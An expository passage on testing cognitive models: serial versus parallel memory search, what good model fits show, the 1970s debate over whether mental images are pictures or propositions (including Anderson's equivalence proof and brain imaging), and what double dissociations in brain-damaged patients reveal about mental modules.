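Psychologists later applied the test to Sternberg's own task, with lists of two made-up words. They slowed a comparison by choosing a list word that sounded like the test word, and they analysed the trials on which the right answer was "no", because these require an exhaustive search. Throughout the experiment, one of the five participants showed the serial pattern and another showed the parallel pattern. The other three changed from serial to parallel when the pause before the test word grew from 0.7 to 2 seconds. An average over all five would have looked serial. Five people are too few to show how common each pattern is, but Sternberg fitted his line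 to averages over his students, which could hide similar differences.

The search may also depend on seemingly harmless details of the procedure. In Sternberg's first experiment the students had to recall the series after answering, but in his second they did not. Corbin and Marquer, in *Effect of a simple experimental control*, found that people who had to recall the digits were consistently slower, and that the curve for their "yes" answers had a different shape. Performance was related to memory span only in the group that had to recall. Defenders of serial scanning therefore reply that some of the contrary evidence comes from tasks that only resemble Sternberg's. This reply is reasonable only if they specify in advance which procedures should produce a serial search.

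### Adding a second target

Another test that Townsend recommends uses displays in which every item is a target, and assumes that people can answer as soon as they have found one. Suppose that each comparison takes either 100 or 150 milliseconds, with equal probability, so that finding a single target takes 125 milliseconds on average. With two targets, a serial search still needs only its first comparison, so the average stays at 125. In an unlimited-capacity parallel search, both comparisons start together and the search ends when the faster one finishes. Both take 150 milliseconds only a quarter of the time, so the average falls to 112.5.

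Experiments of this kind mostly use visual displays, not remembered lists, and Townsend judged that on the whole they favoured parallel processing. He said only that "many" limited-capacity parallel models predict a gain in speed from a second target, and some do not. If comparison times are exponentially distributed and the comparisons share a fixed capacity, two comparisons each running at half speed produce their first finish after the same average time as one at full speed, so the second target makes no difference, as in a serial search.

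Single-target trials must show only the target. Some experimenters have put a pronounceable non-word next to the target word. A serial search that sometimes began with the non-word would be slower on those trials, so a gain from a second target would no longer count against a serial model. For this reason, White, Palmer and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Negative effects of redundant targets* that an experiment by Shepherdson and Miller, widely relevant to reading, did not test the serial model.

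The benefit of a second target also depends on how people respond. In experiments with letters, people who press a button only when a target is present respond faster to two targets than to one. Several experiments that made people choose between two buttons found no such gain. People may process the letters in parallel while the choice of button hides the benefit, so a missing gain is weak evidence for serial search.

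White and colleagues also found that the usual prediction for serial search was wrong because it didn't account for errors. With errors included, serial search predicts that a second target slows people down slightly. Suppose that people mistake one target in twenty for a non-target, and that each comparison takes 200 milliseconds. On a single-target trial, that mistake leads to a wrong answer, which researchers exclude from the average for correct responses. With two targets, people searching serially go on to the second item and usually answer correctly, but 200 milliseconds later. These late answers raise the average for correct responses by nearly 10 milliseconds.

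Experiments with pairs of written words have tested whether search is serial or parallel. When people judged the colour of the print, a second target made them faster, which contradicts the standard serial model for that task. When they judged meaning, a second target consistently made them slower. Serial search predicts this slowing, but so does one version of parallel search with fixed capacity, and the experiments did not distinguish between the two.

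### Pairs that a single comparison can settle

The *parallel-serial tester*, which Townsend developed from an earlier design by Snodgrass, can distinguish serial search even from some parallel searches in which the items share a fixed capacity. In three separate tasks, people see two patterns side by side, each either A or B, and say where the A is, whether both patterns are A, or whether at least one is. Certain sums of average response times across the tasks must be equal if the search is serial and must differ if it is parallel.

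One such equality involves only displays for which a single comparison is enough. When the task is to locate the A in AB or BA, checking either pattern shows where it is. When the task is to decide whether both patterns are A, finding one B in BB is enough to answer no. When the task is to decide whether either pattern is A, finding one A in AA is enough to answer yes.

Suppose identifying an A takes 100 milliseconds on average and identifying a B takes 150. The starting position of a serial search cannot depend on which pattern is there, because no pattern has been identified yet. If the search always starts on the left, AB takes 100 milliseconds and BA takes 150. If it starts on either side equally often, both average 125. In either case, the times for AB and BA add up to 250 milliseconds, as do the times for AA and BB.

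In a parallel search with unlimited capacity and no variation in these times, the A always finishes first in a mixed display. AB and BA then take 100 milliseconds each, for a sum of 200, while AA and BB still add up to 250. If the times are exponentially distributed and the comparisons share a fixed capacity, AB and BA take 120 milliseconds each, and the sums are 240 and 250. An experimenter would need many trials to detect such a small difference, and it vanishes if A and B take equally long to identify.

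The test assumes that people stop as soon as they know the answer, that errors are few and have no important relation to speed, and that people search in the same way in all three tasks. Townsend concedes that critics could question the last assumption. In the few experiments that had used the test, people seemed forced to process complex patterns serially but showed signs of processing simple ones in parallel. Whether search is serial may therefore differ even between two similar tasks.

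Accuracy can also help distinguish serial from parallel processing. An experimenter can show five items together for 200 milliseconds, or one after another for 200 milliseconds each. A serial process would have only about 40 milliseconds per item when the items appear together, so it should make more mistakes in that condition. A parallel process with enough capacity should do equally well in both. Such experiments supported parallel processing, but they concerned brief visual displays, and their logic assumes that showing items one after another does not disturb a serial process.

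These tests all rest on the assumption that people compare the test item with each remembered item, and that only the order of the comparisons is in question. Nosofsky, Little and colleagues (2011) considered models of Sternberg's task in which the answer depends instead on how similar the test item is to the stored items taken together. Duhem's objection to crucial experiments also applies here. Even a perfect test that refuted serial search would not show that the search was parallel in the sense the experimenters had in mind.

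### How much a good fit shows

Researchers often support such models by adjusting their free parameters until the predicted response times closely match the recorded ones. Roberts and Pashler (2000), in *How persuasive is a good fit?*, argue that this is a mistake. A close match does not show how many other results the model could have matched, how firmly the data exclude the results it could not match, or whether such results were ever likely. Readers need to know all three to judge how strongly the match supports the model.

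If a parallel-search model allows a different processing speed for every list length, it can reproduce any six average response times, whether or not they fall on a straight line. Its fit to Sternberg's data is therefore not evidence for it. A parallel model with one fixed capacity, shared as described above, must predict a straight line. Sternberg's students could easily have produced a curve, which would have refuted this model. The serial model also predicts a straight line and could have been refuted in the same way, so Sternberg's result does not settle whether the search is serial or parallel.

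Roberts and Pashler recommend working out what a theory rules out, and then checking whether plausible alternative results would have contradicted it. They also said they knew of no lasting theory whose early support had come from good fits alone. Rodgers and Rowe offered six counterexamples, including Kepler's work. In their *Reply to Rodgers and Rowe (2002)*, Roberts and Pashler answered that Kepler's work was an example of the practice they recommend, because it was clear how his theory limited the possible observations. This seems right about Kepler, and it narrows their complaint to fits that could hardly have failed.

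The same problem arises when researchers use fitted models to decide which organisms have minds. Mimosa plants fold their leaves when disturbed, but stop if the disturbance is repeated and harmless, such as falling drops of water. The researchers who reported this called it habituation, a form of learning, and suggested that plants learn by mechanisms similar to those of animals. Some botanists consider the analogy superficial, and there are similar disputes about bacteria.

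The philosopher Carrie Figdor proposes using mathematical models to get past such conflicting intuitions. One of her examples is the *drift-diffusion model*, in which noisy evidence builds up until it reaches one of two boundaries and triggers the corresponding choice. The model fits human decisions, and researchers have also fitted it to fruit fly behaviour. Figdor takes this as strong evidence, though not proof, that flies make decisions.

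Gamboa (2023) objects in *On Cognitive Modeling and Other Minds* that some successful models may only redescribe behaviour. In a 1960 experiment, people used nine facts about each of a hundred individuals, such as school grades, to judge their intelligence. A weighted sum of the facts predicted the judgements accurately, but this doesn't show that anyone calculated one. In some tasks of this kind, a simple rule of thumb that ignores most of the facts fits as well or better.

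Gamboa restricts the argument to *process models*, which make separate predictions about the final choice and about what happens on the way to it, such as how long it takes. The drift-diffusion model qualifies because it predicts the distribution of response times as well as the choices. A Bayesian model also qualifies. In it, the system predicts what each possible stimulus would look like, compares these predictions with the noisy input and updates the probability of each alternative until one is probable enough to choose. Under certain assumptions, researchers can convert the parameters of either model into parameters for the other that give the same choices and response times.

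Figdor's point that evidence can fall short of proof does not answer this objection, because a fly's choices and response times would support both accounts equally. These data could still count against other models that predict a different distribution of times. Gamboa does not claim that the two accounts will always be indistinguishable. Advocates of the Bayesian model prefer it partly because it specifies how sensory input becomes evidence, which the drift-diffusion model leaves out, and they have improved its fit by representing the input more precisely.

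Statistical methods for choosing between models help with a different problem, overfitting. A model with more free parameters can fit random errors in one data set and then fail on the next, so these methods penalise complexity. They do so in different ways and often favour different models. Gamboa suggests also looking at physical mechanisms, but weighting that evidence differently for different organisms. A shared mechanism may be a useful sign of shared cognition between humans and other mammals. In more distant relatives, evolution may have produced a different mechanism that does a similar job, so the absence of a shared mechanism would be only weak evidence against shared cognition.

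## Whether mental images are pictures or descriptions

Serial and parallel searches make the same comparisons and differ only in timing. In the 1970s psychologists disagreed about something more fundamental, the kind of representation the mind works on when people imagine things.

When people are asked whether a horse's tail reaches past its knees, they say that the answer becomes clear only when they form an image of the horse (Kosslyn, Pinker and colleagues, 1979). Everyone in the dispute accepted that people have such experiences. Stephen Kosslyn, Roger Shepard and Allan Paivio thought that the underlying representations share some of the spatial properties of pictures. Zenon Pylyshyn thought that they consist of *propositions*, abstract statements that can be true or false. Different sentences, such as an active sentence and its passive version, can express the same proposition, so on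 this view the mind uses one code for what people see and what they read.

Kosslyn's group said that mental images *depict* things. Any part of an image of a car represents part of the car, whereas the word "my" in "my car" does not. An image that shows a shape must also show it at some size and angle, while a description can leave both out.

### Timing imagined movements

In Shepard's experiments with Lynn Cooper, people saw a tilted letter and decided whether it was normal or mirror-reversed. They took longer the further the letter was from upright, and in studies of this kind the time often rose linearly with the angle. Shepard and Cooper concluded that people rotate a mental image of the letter through the positions between its tilted position and upright.

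Kosslyn found a similar effect of distance in 1973. People who focused on one part of an imagined object took longer to "see" parts that were further away. But more items also lay in between, so a network of propositions could explain the result if attention moves along it one link at a time. Kosslyn and two colleagues then varied the distance and the number of intervening letters separately, and each affected the times independently.

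In another of their experiments, people memorised a map of an imaginary island with seven objects on it, such as a hut and a tree. The 21 distances between pairs of objects were all different. People pictured the map, focused on one object and scanned to another when they heard its name. Scanning again took longer when the distance was greater. A control group also pictured the map and focused on an object, but only had to say whether the named object was on the map, without having to use the image to decide. Distance made no difference to their response times.

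Kosslyn also asked people to look for parts of imagined animals. They found a cat's head faster than its claws, although claws are more closely associated with cats. People who were not told to use imagery verified the claws faster than the head. These results count against the idea that people in both conditions search the same list of properties, with the strongest associations at the top, but they do not exclude every theory based on propositions.

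Anderson (1978), in *The Status of Arguments Concerning Representations for Mental Imagery*, argued that no behavioural experiment could exclude every version of either the picture theory or the description theory. He had earlier defended the propositional view, on which images are descriptions, but he also thought that the standard objections to mental pictures failed. Pylyshyn had argued, for example, that the mind needs an abstract code to translate between pictures and words. Anderson replied that if translating between two codes always required a third, translating into the third would require a fourth, and so on for ever.

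### Anderson's proof

Anderson divided a model into three kinds of process. *Encoding*, E, turns a stimulus S into an internal representation. *Transformation*, T, turns one representation into another, and *decoding*, D, turns a representation into a response. If a model transforms its representation once, its response to S is D(T(E(S))).

Suppose a rival model uses a different kind of representation, and let f be a rule that translates the first model's representations into the rival's. The rule must be one-to-one, meaning that it never gives two representations the same translation, and both f and its inverse, f⁻¹, must be computable. The rival then uses these processes, which apply from right to left:

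E* = fE

T* = fTf⁻¹

D* = Df⁻¹

The rival encodes a stimulus as the first model would and translates the result. To transform a representation, it translates back, applies the original transformation and translates again. To respond, it translates back and decodes. Each f⁻¹ cancels the f before it, so

D*T*E*(S) = Df⁻¹fTf⁻¹fE(S) = DTE(S)

The two models always give the same response. Adding more transformations makes no difference, because the translations between them cancel too.

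Anderson called the condition on f the preservation of internal distinctions. A description that listed a letter's strokes without their positions would not satisfy it, because p and d would have the same description. The proof therefore covers only rivals that keep all the information in the original representation.

The algebra does not guarantee that the two models respond equally fast. Suppose the first model needs 20 milliseconds for a transformation, while the rival needs 8 to translate back, 20 for the transformation and 12 to translate again. The rival takes 40 milliseconds, and to match the first model it would have to do all three steps in 20. Anderson assumed that a rival could always be fast enough. He accepted that knowledge of the brain might rule this out, but in 1978 nobody knew enough to tell whether it did. He also thought the assumption would seldom matter in practice,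 because there is usually a more direct way to compute T* than these three steps.

Anderson's example was Shepard and Cooper's task. In the picture model, a letter is a grid of 1s and 0s that records which squares are filled. The model turns the grid in small steps until the letter is upright, then compares it with a stored grid. Anderson did not give the size of the steps, but if each were 10 degrees, a letter tilted by 90 degrees would need nine steps.

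In the propositional model, an R consists of five straight lines and a half-circle. Propositions give their lengths, the angles between them and the direction of each important point relative to the letter's axis. Tilting the letter changes only these directions, so the model can rotate the letter by reducing an angle, without converting the description back into a grid. Nine reductions of ten degrees bring the letter upright. The model then compares it with a stored description, and a mirror-reversed R fails to match because its points lie in the wrong directions.

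| Time, at 20 ms per step | Picture model | Propositional model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 ms | Grid shows R tilted by 90° | Angle is 90° |
| 20 ms | Grid shows R tilted by 80° | Angle is 80° |
| 100 ms | Grid shows R tilted by 40° | Angle is 40° |
| 180 ms | Grid shows R upright | Angle is 0° |

Kosslyn and James Pomerantz had objected that a half-turn should be especially easy for a propositional system, because it could swap left with right and top with bottom. Anderson replied that a computer can also give a grid a half-turn in one step. Neither kind of representation requires gradual turning, so theorists have to add it to both models as an assumption.

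The straight line in the response times is therefore evidence for gradual turning, whatever is being turned. If people had handled a half-turn as quickly as a ten-degree turn, both models would have been wrong. Anderson pointed out that proving a model wrong also proves all its behavioural equivalents wrong. In Popper's terms, behaviourally equivalent models have the same potential falsifiers, so one experiment can rule out the whole class, including models nobody has thought of. But the experiment rules out only particular combinations of representation and process, so evidence against a grid that turns gradually would not rule out a grid that can turn in one jump.

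Anderson argued that if a model has many equivalents, we can be more confident in its basic truth, because there are more ways for it to be true. This seems right only for what the equivalents have in common. Equivalence may make us more confident that something inside the head changes gradually, but not that what changes is a picture.

### Objections to the proof

Hayes-Roth (1978), in *Distinguishing theories of representation*, accused Anderson of five fallacies. One was the belief that behavioural data cannot distinguish between alternative models. This would be false as a general claim, but Anderson stressed that many models make different predictions and denied only that behaviour could settle what kind of representation people use.

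Hayes-Roth also rejected the assumption that an invertible function connects the states of rival theories. This objection is more serious because the proof depends on such a function. If someone remembers only that a lamp was beside a chair, a proposition can represent just that, but an ordinary picture has to put the lamp on one side or the other. Anderson's own picture model avoided the problem by storing separate small pictures and linking them with verbal labels such as "beside", but this made the model much less purely pictorial than its name suggests.

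Hayes-Roth alleged two more fallacies, both about credibility: that propositional models deserve equal credence just because they can account for the same data, and that propositional descriptions are parsimonious. The proof supports neither belief. Anderson acknowledged that it showed nothing about which model was simpler, although he found his propositional account of letter rotation the more plausible of the two.

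The remaining charge was that Anderson thought image models useless for research unless someone spelled them out. He had complained that imagery theorists would not say exactly what an image was, but he made an exception for a computer simulation by Kosslyn and Steven Shwartz, in which an image is a set of points with locations in two dimensions.

Hayes-Roth held more broadly that differences in representation can change performance qualitatively. An example from Simon's *On the Forms of Mental Representation* helps to show why. Someone could find out whether two lines in a figure cross by proving a theorem, solving a pair of equations or drawing the figure and looking. All three methods give the same answer but require very different work. Anderson replied to examples like this that the amount of work depends on the available processes. A map seems the natural way to check whether three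 cities lie on a straight line, but a table of distances also works, since the two shorter distances must add up to the longest.

Kosslyn and colleagues dismissed the proof as "totally uninteresting" because it only adds an operation and its inverse to an existing theory. They referred readers to a critique by Pylyshyn, their main opponent, for the details. Anderson answered Hayes-Roth and Pylyshyn in *Further arguments concerning representations for mental imagery* (1979).

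Kosslyn's group took the letter example more seriously. They asked why a propositional system would rotate the letter at all, since it stores shape separately from orientation and could compare shapes directly. A grid cannot separate shape from orientation, so it has to turn the letter upright before comparing it with a template. They argued that rotating the letter in small steps also makes the match more accurate.

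They then proposed a test that could tell the rival mechanisms apart. Their simulation rotates an image by moving its points one after another, so a larger image should take longer to rotate, and the extra time should grow with the angle. For example, if each grid square takes 0.05 milliseconds per step, a small letter occupying 400 squares would take 20 milliseconds per step, and a large one occupying 1,600 would take 80.

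| Tilt | Small letter, grid | Large letter, grid | Either letter, single angle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30° | 60 ms | 240 ms | 60 ms |
| 90° | 180 ms | 720 ms | 180 ms |

Kosslyn's group said their early data favoured this prediction. If so, the results count against Anderson's propositional model as he described it. He could still amend the model so that each reduction in the angle takes longer for larger letters, but by Popper's rule the change would be a poor one unless it led to a new prediction.

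The grid model's prediction about size also depends on an optional assumption. In a commentary published with the paper by Kosslyn and colleagues, Geoffrey Hinton suggested that their simulation would work better if every square had its own processor. The number of squares would then no longer matter, so a failed prediction about size would not refute grids in general.

Hinton thought the grid theory was wrong anyway. He asked readers to imagine two equal triangles, one upright and one inverted, with the tip of the inverted triangle touching the middle of the other's base. The figure contains a central diamond and two slanting parallelograms. People often find the diamond, but have much more trouble finding the parallelograms in a mental image than in a drawing. If the mental image were an unorganised grid, they should be able to regroup its lines as easily as on paper. Hinton proposed that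 people store a structured description of the parts, with continuously adjustable positions and angles. His example is strong evidence against an unorganised grid, but weaker evidence against Anderson's collection of labelled pictures, which already divides a scene into parts.

Another commentator, Philip Johnson-Laird, objected to the way both sides had framed the question. A Turing machine, an abstract computer that works on a string of symbols, can carry out any procedure that a psychologist can specify exactly. The claim that propositions are sufficient is therefore true of every adequate theory, and no experiment could refute it. Johnson-Laird also asked whether the statement that an image must have a size and an orientation was true only by definition.

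### Whether beliefs change the result

Pylyshyn agreed that a model must do more than match a person's answers. He wanted strong equivalence, which requires the model to use the same procedure as the person, and thought that three kinds of behavioural evidence could help establish it. One is relative complexity: problems that are harder for people should also be harder for a good model. Another is the errors people make. For example, people who memorise printed letters tend to confuse letters that sound alike, which suggests that they store sounds.

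His third kind of evidence concerned intermediate states. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon recorded someone thinking aloud while solving DONALD + GERALD = ROBERT, a puzzle in which each letter stands for a digit and D is 5. They mapped the person's reasoning as 238 points and wrote a program with 14 rules that reproduced about 80 per cent of it.

These tests can eliminate many models, but they would not separate Anderson's two accounts of letter rotation. Larger tilts are harder for both models, and each position of the grid corresponds to a value of the angle. With suitable assumptions about faults, the models could also make the same mistakes. *Confirmation and the Computational Paradigm* makes the stronger claim that none of this evidence bears on the choice between computational models unless the states in the models correlate systematically with types of brain state.

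Pylyshyn proposed a further test, *cognitive penetrability*. A process is cognitively penetrable if changing what a person believes changes the process in a way that makes sense given the new belief. He argued that such a process cannot be part of the mind's fixed machinery, so if beliefs affect how long people take to scan a mental image, the scanning time does not simply reflect a built-in spatial medium.

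In *Seeing and Visualizing*, Pylyshyn illustrates how knowledge could produce results that seem to come from the image itself. Ian Howard dropped metal rings behind a screen and asked people to catch them by poking a rod through one of several holes. Their timing implied that they expected the rings to fall at a constant speed, and heavier rings to fall faster. Falling objects actually accelerate, and without air resistance their weight makes no difference. Pylyshyn suggests that people's images of falling objects would follow the same mistaken beliefs.

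Liam Bannon applied this reasoning to the island map. He first replicated Kosslyn's result, then asked people to give the second place's compass bearing from the first instead of reporting when they "arrived" there. Distance no longer affected their response times, and other researchers, including Ronald Finke and Steven Pinker, later obtained the same result. Kosslyn's own control group had also shown no distance effect, but they could answer without consulting the map's layout. Bannon's result is harder for Kosslyn to explain because giving a compass bearing seems to require consulting the layout.

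Critics also suspected that people were producing the times they thought the experimenter wanted. Charles Richman and two colleagues used a map with two equally long roads, one signposted as 80 miles and the other as 20. People took longer to scan the road labelled 80 miles. Kosslyn and colleagues replied that this showed only that expectations can affect scanning, not that they explained the original results. When Kosslyn's group told 26 people that nearby objects might be hard to distinguish, they predicted longer times for shorter distances, the opposite of what happens in the real experiment.

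Pylyshyn also ran rotation experiments, in which people mentally turned a geometric figure and judged whether a smaller shape was part of it. Their response times increased with the angle of rotation, at a rate that depended on practice, the figure and how natural a part the smaller shape was. Kosslyn's group replied that less natural parts might slow the comparison rather than the rotation, and that people might choose a rotation speed before they start.

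The compass experiment refutes the claim that people must cross all the intervening space whenever they use an imagined map, but not the claim that they can scan a picture-like image when asked to. Kosslyn's group predicted that beliefs would affect how people construct and transform images but not the underlying spatial medium. They admitted that it would be hard to distinguish effects on the medium from the others experimentally. Without an independent way to do so, they could attribute almost any effect of belief to construction or transformation.

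### What the brain added

Anderson concluded that behaviour could not settle the matter "barring decisive physiological data". He imagined opening the brain and finding a grid of data on its surface that corresponded to a picture of the imagined object. He thought it would be unreasonable to doubt that evidence, and he considered such a discovery unlikely but not impossible.

He also discussed whether other considerations, such as simplicity and efficiency, could help. A single code for everything would be simplest. Three codes seemed to him more efficient, since programmers had found it useful to give the language INTERLISP separate formats for lists, arrays and strings. He concluded that such arguments might show how many codes the mind has, but not what they are like.

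In the 1990s brain scans provided something closer to Anderson's grid. Area 17, at the back of the brain, is the first part of the cortex to receive signals from the eyes and is laid out as a distorted map of the visual field. Kosslyn and Ochsner's *In search of occipital activation during visual mental imagery* describes an experiment in which people closed their eyes, pictured a capital letter and judged, for example, whether it had any curved lines. Small imagined letters produced more activity towards the back of the area, where the centre of the visual field is mapped, and large ones produced more activity further forward.

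This activity might still be a by-product, like the heat from a reading lamp. Martha Farah and two colleagues tested a patient before and after surgeons removed the occipital lobe, at the rear of the brain, on one side. The patient imagined approaching an object until it seemed too large to fit in the image, and the researchers used the estimated distance to calculate the maximum width of the image. After the operation, this width had fallen by about half. Kosslyn and Ochsner took this as proof that the visual cortex contributes to imagery. However, the operation would also have removed about half of the patient's field of vision, so the patient may have been reporting how close objects now looked when seen. Pylyshyn mentions a similar suggestion, that some imagery problems after brain damage result from lost knowledge of how things look.

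Per Roland and Balázs Gulyás found no activity in area 17 in their imagery experiments. Kosslyn and Ochsner suggested that people may have been daydreaming in pictures during rest, which was the comparison condition, and that some tasks may not have required imagery. They also pointed to differences between people. In the letter experiment, 3 of the 16 participants did not show the usual slower responses to small images, and the difference in brain activity became more significant when the researchers excluded them. These explanations are plausible, but they make the theory harder to refute unless researchers specify in advance which tasks and which people should activate area 17. Selecting people by their response times also assumes that a disputed behavioural effect is a reliable sign of imagery.

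In a commentary published alongside Kosslyn and Ochsner's, Morris Moscovitch and two colleagues pointed out that scans of healthy people can show that an area is active during imagery, but not that imagery needs it. Brain stimulation tests this more directly. In 1999 a team including Kosslyn and the neurologist Alvaro Pascual-Leone applied magnetic pulses over the visual cortex before people compared patterns of stripes. The pulses impaired performance both when people saw the stripes and when they imagined them.

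Together, these findings partly satisfy Anderson's condition. They make it hard to argue that a map-like part of the brain plays no role in imagery. But nobody has found the finished picture he described, and activity in a map-like area does not show that the rest of the brain uses it as a picture. Propositions could still guide that activity or account for part of imagery.

The answer may also vary from person to person. Robert Abelson, another of the 1979 commentators, noted that 10 to 12 per cent of people report little or no imagery, and asked whether they solve the same problems in some other way. In 2015 the neurologist Adam Zeman and two colleagues named this condition *aphantasia*. Zeman had earlier studied a man known as MX, who suddenly lost the ability to form images but still performed normally on standard tests of visual imagery. When MX tried to picture famous faces, he had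 less activity than other people towards the back of the brain and more towards the front. Zeman's team concluded that he was using a different strategy, although his test scores did not reveal it.

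## Inferring mental modules from patients with brain damage

Most patients studied in cognitive neuropsychology have lost an ability, unlike MX, whose test scores did not fall when he lost his mental images. Researchers use such losses to infer how a healthy mind is organised. They usually assume that the mind consists of *modules*, components that each do a particular job, such as recognising faces, and that an injury can damage one module and leave the others working.

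A patient who has lost ability X but kept ability Y shows a *single dissociation*. This is weak evidence that X and Y have separate modules, because X may just be harder than Y. *Double Dissociations Emerge in a Flat Attractor Network* (Malharin, Mancini and Magnuson, 2024) compares a single dissociation to a knee injury that stops someone running but not walking, although both depend on the knee. If a second patient has lost Y but kept X, the two patients together show a *double dissociation*. Difficulty alone can't easily explain this, so many psychologists regard double dissociations as the best initial evidence for separate modules.

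### Two patients who named pictures

*Category-Specific Naming and Comprehension Impairment* (Hillis and Caramazza, 1991) describes two such patients. J.J., a 67-year-old retired executive, had suffered a stroke. P.S., a 45-year-old who ran a small contracting business, had received a severe blow to the head. Both men's main damage was to the left temporal lobe. They tried to name the same 144 pictures, 46 of which showed animals.

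Six months after his stroke, J.J. named 91.3 per cent of the animals but only 20.4 per cent of the other pictures. At the same stage P.S. named 39.1 per cent of the animals, 25.0 per cent of the vegetables and 89.5 per cent of everything else. Their definitions of spoken words showed a similar contrast. J.J. described a heron as a bird with a long neck and legs that lives near water, while P.S. called it "a fish". P.S. said that an apricot was like a peach but smaller, while J.J. knew only that it was some kind of fruit. Because both patients had trouble naming things and understanding words, Hillis and Caramazza concluded that the damage had affected the patients' knowledge of meanings.

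J.J. did best with animals. Other researchers had suggested that patients find animals hard to name because animals look so alike, but that can't explain this result. Familiarity doesn't explain the results either, since P.S., who had trouble with animals, hunted and watched wildlife documentaries.

Hillis and Caramazza concluded that the brain organises word meanings by category, but left open how. The brain may store the meanings of animal words close together, so that one injury damages many of them. Alternatively, each meaning may be a set of features, such as "furry" and "four-legged", and losing a few shared features would damage the meanings of most animal words even if the brain had no separate store for them. J.J. was also relatively good at naming vehicles, and P.S. was relatively bad at it. Hillis and Caramazza speculated that this was because vehicles, like animals, move.

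### Which losses rule out which architectures

Inferring separate modules from a double dissociation depends on assumptions about the damage. Suppose abilities X and Y could have any of three architectures. In P, both need a shared module, and each also needs a module of its own. In Q, each has its own module and they share nothing. In R, a single module serves both. The table lists the losses possible under each architecture, given different assumptions about the damage.

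| Architecture | One lesion, all-or-none | Several lesions, all-or-none | One lesion, possibly partial |
|---|---|---|---|
| P: shared module plus one each | X only, Y only, or both | X only, Y only, or both | X only, Y only, or both |
| Q: two separate modules | X only or Y only | X only, Y only, or both | X only or Y only |
| R: one module for both | Both | Both | X only, Y only, or both |

If every patient has exactly one lesion, which either destroys a module completely or leaves it untouched, then a patient who has lost both abilities refutes Q, and a double dissociation refutes R. P permits every pattern of loss, so none can refute it. Even if no patient ever lost both abilities, a supporter of P could say that no lesion had yet damaged the shared module.

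Real brain injuries are seldom confined to one place. J.J.'s scan showed damage in three places, and P.S. had damage in both temporal lobes and a frontal lobe. Two lesions can destroy both of Q's modules, so a patient who has lost both abilities refutes Q only if the patient had a single lesion.

Partial damage is harder to interpret, because a shortage of one resource can produce a single dissociation, though not a double one. Suppose that R's module contains 100 interchangeable units, and that X needs at least 60 of them and Y at least 30. An injury that leaves 45 units abolishes X and spares Y, but no injury to R can abolish Y and spare X. For the same reason, J.J. and P.S. can't differ only in how much of some general resource they have left. Whoever had more of it should have done at least as well on every kind of picture, yet each man did clearly better than the other on one kind.

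But injuries also differ in location. Suppose that every unit in R's module serves both abilities, but X gets two-thirds of its support from the left half and Y gets two-thirds from the right. If an ability fails when it loses more than half its support, destroying the left half abolishes X and spares Y, and destroying the right half does the opposite. A double dissociation therefore refutes R if damage is all-or-none, or if partial injuries differ only in severity, but not otherwise. Even if the two halves are called separate modules, each serves both abilities, whereas the double dissociation was supposed to show that each ability has its own module. The feature account of J.J. and P.S. works in much the same way.

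### What a long series of patients could reveal

In *On the Methods of Cognitive Neuropsychology*, Glymour (1994) works out in general how much patients can reveal about mental architecture. He represents an architecture as a graph of points joined by arrows. Some points are inputs, such as a heard word, some are responses, such as speech, and the points between them are hidden modules. An injury deletes points or arrows, and a patient loses a capacity if the injury breaks any path that normally serves it.

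Glymour also assumes that all healthy people have the same graph, that information never travels in a loop, that each capacity is either normal or lost, and that every possible combination of deletions eventually turns up in some patient. A scientist examines patients one at a time and, after each, guesses which graph on a list of candidates is the normal one. The method succeeds if the guesses eventually settle on the true graph for good, whichever candidate that is and whatever order the patients arrive in. The scientist may never know that this has happened, because the next patient could always show a new pattern.

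One of Glymour's lists contains six graphs, each with two inputs and two responses. If the inputs are a heard word and a written word, and the responses are saying the word and writing it, there are four capacities: repeating, taking dictation, reading aloud and copying. In one graph the capacities are fully separable, so any combination of losses can occur. In another, everything passes through a central hub. A patient who can still repeat and copy must have the hub and all its connections intact, and so must also be able to read aloud and take dictation. In each of the other four graphs, one capacity also needs something the others do not, so a patient can lose that capacity alone.

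The scientist can solve this problem by always choosing the graph that permits the fewest patterns among those that permit every pattern seen so far. The first guess is the hub. A patient who has lost only the ability to read aloud refutes it, and the scientist switches to the graph in which reading aloud can fail alone. If a later patient has lost only the ability to copy, the fully separable graph is the only one left.

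Double dissociations have no special status in this procedure. Suppose one patient has lost both capacities that start from a heard word, and another has lost both that start from a written word. All six graphs permit this double dissociation, whereas the single patient who has lost only reading aloud rules out the hub. Glymour therefore agrees with the neuropsychologist Alfonso Caramazza that it matters which patterns occur, not whether they are single or double dissociations.

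Even under these assumptions, data from patients cannot reveal redundant structure, just as Moore's experimenter could not detect the counter's extra states. Glymour adds a seventh graph, which has an additional hidden module but permits exactly the same losses as one of the original six. With this graph among the candidates, no method is guaranteed to identify the true one. Jeffrey and Daniel Bub suggested that the whole graph would be identifiable if every module had its own specific input and response. Glymour thought this was correct but "extraordinarily optimistic".

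Inferring modules is much harder if damage can be partial. Suppose that reading aloud depends on the hub more heavily than any other capacity does. A slight injury to the hub could then abolish only reading aloud, the same pattern that refuted the hub when damage was assumed to be total. Glymour calls the task "hopeless" on these assumptions, unless researchers already know which capacities depend most heavily on each module.

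Tim Shallice, another neuropsychologist, had argued that double dissociations avoid this difficulty because they show that at least one ability uses a module the other doesn't need. Glymour's counterexample is a system that recognises rectangles and ovals by passing both through two modules in turn. Ovals are harder for the first module to process, and rectangles are harder for the second. After a slight injury to the first module, the system can't recognise ovals but can still recognise rectangles. The reverse happens after a slight injury to the second, although both shapes need both modules. The double dissociation still shows that there is more than one module, but not that either shape can be recognised without using both.

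### A damaged network that lost different kinds of words

Patients with *deep dyslexia* make errors of meaning when they read aloud, such as saying "tree" for "forest". They usually read concrete words better than abstract ones. A patient known as PW read 67 per cent of concrete words and 13 per cent of abstract ones. Another dyslexic patient, CAV, showed the opposite pattern, reading 36 per cent of concrete words and 55 per cent of abstract ones. The standard inference would be that the mind has separate modules for concrete and abstract words.

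*Effects of Word Abstractness in a Connectionist Model of Deep Dyslexia* (Plaut and Shallice, 1991) describes a neural network that had no such modules. It mapped 32 units representing letters to 98 units representing features of meaning, and then to 61 units representing speech sounds. Ten "clean-up" units exchanged signals with the meaning units and moved a roughly correct meaning towards the exact one. The network learned 20 concrete and 20 abstract words, in pairs such as TART and TACT. The concrete words averaged 18.2 features of meaning, and the abstract words 4.7.

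Once the network could read every word, Plaut and Shallice removed a share of the connections, chosen at random, at one of five places. They repeated this 50 times for each place and severity. Across all the lesions, the network read 55 per cent of concrete words and 49 per cent of abstract ones. Nearly all of this advantage for concrete words came from damage to the direct pathway from letters to meaning. When they removed half or more of the connections to or from the clean-up units, the network read abstract words better.

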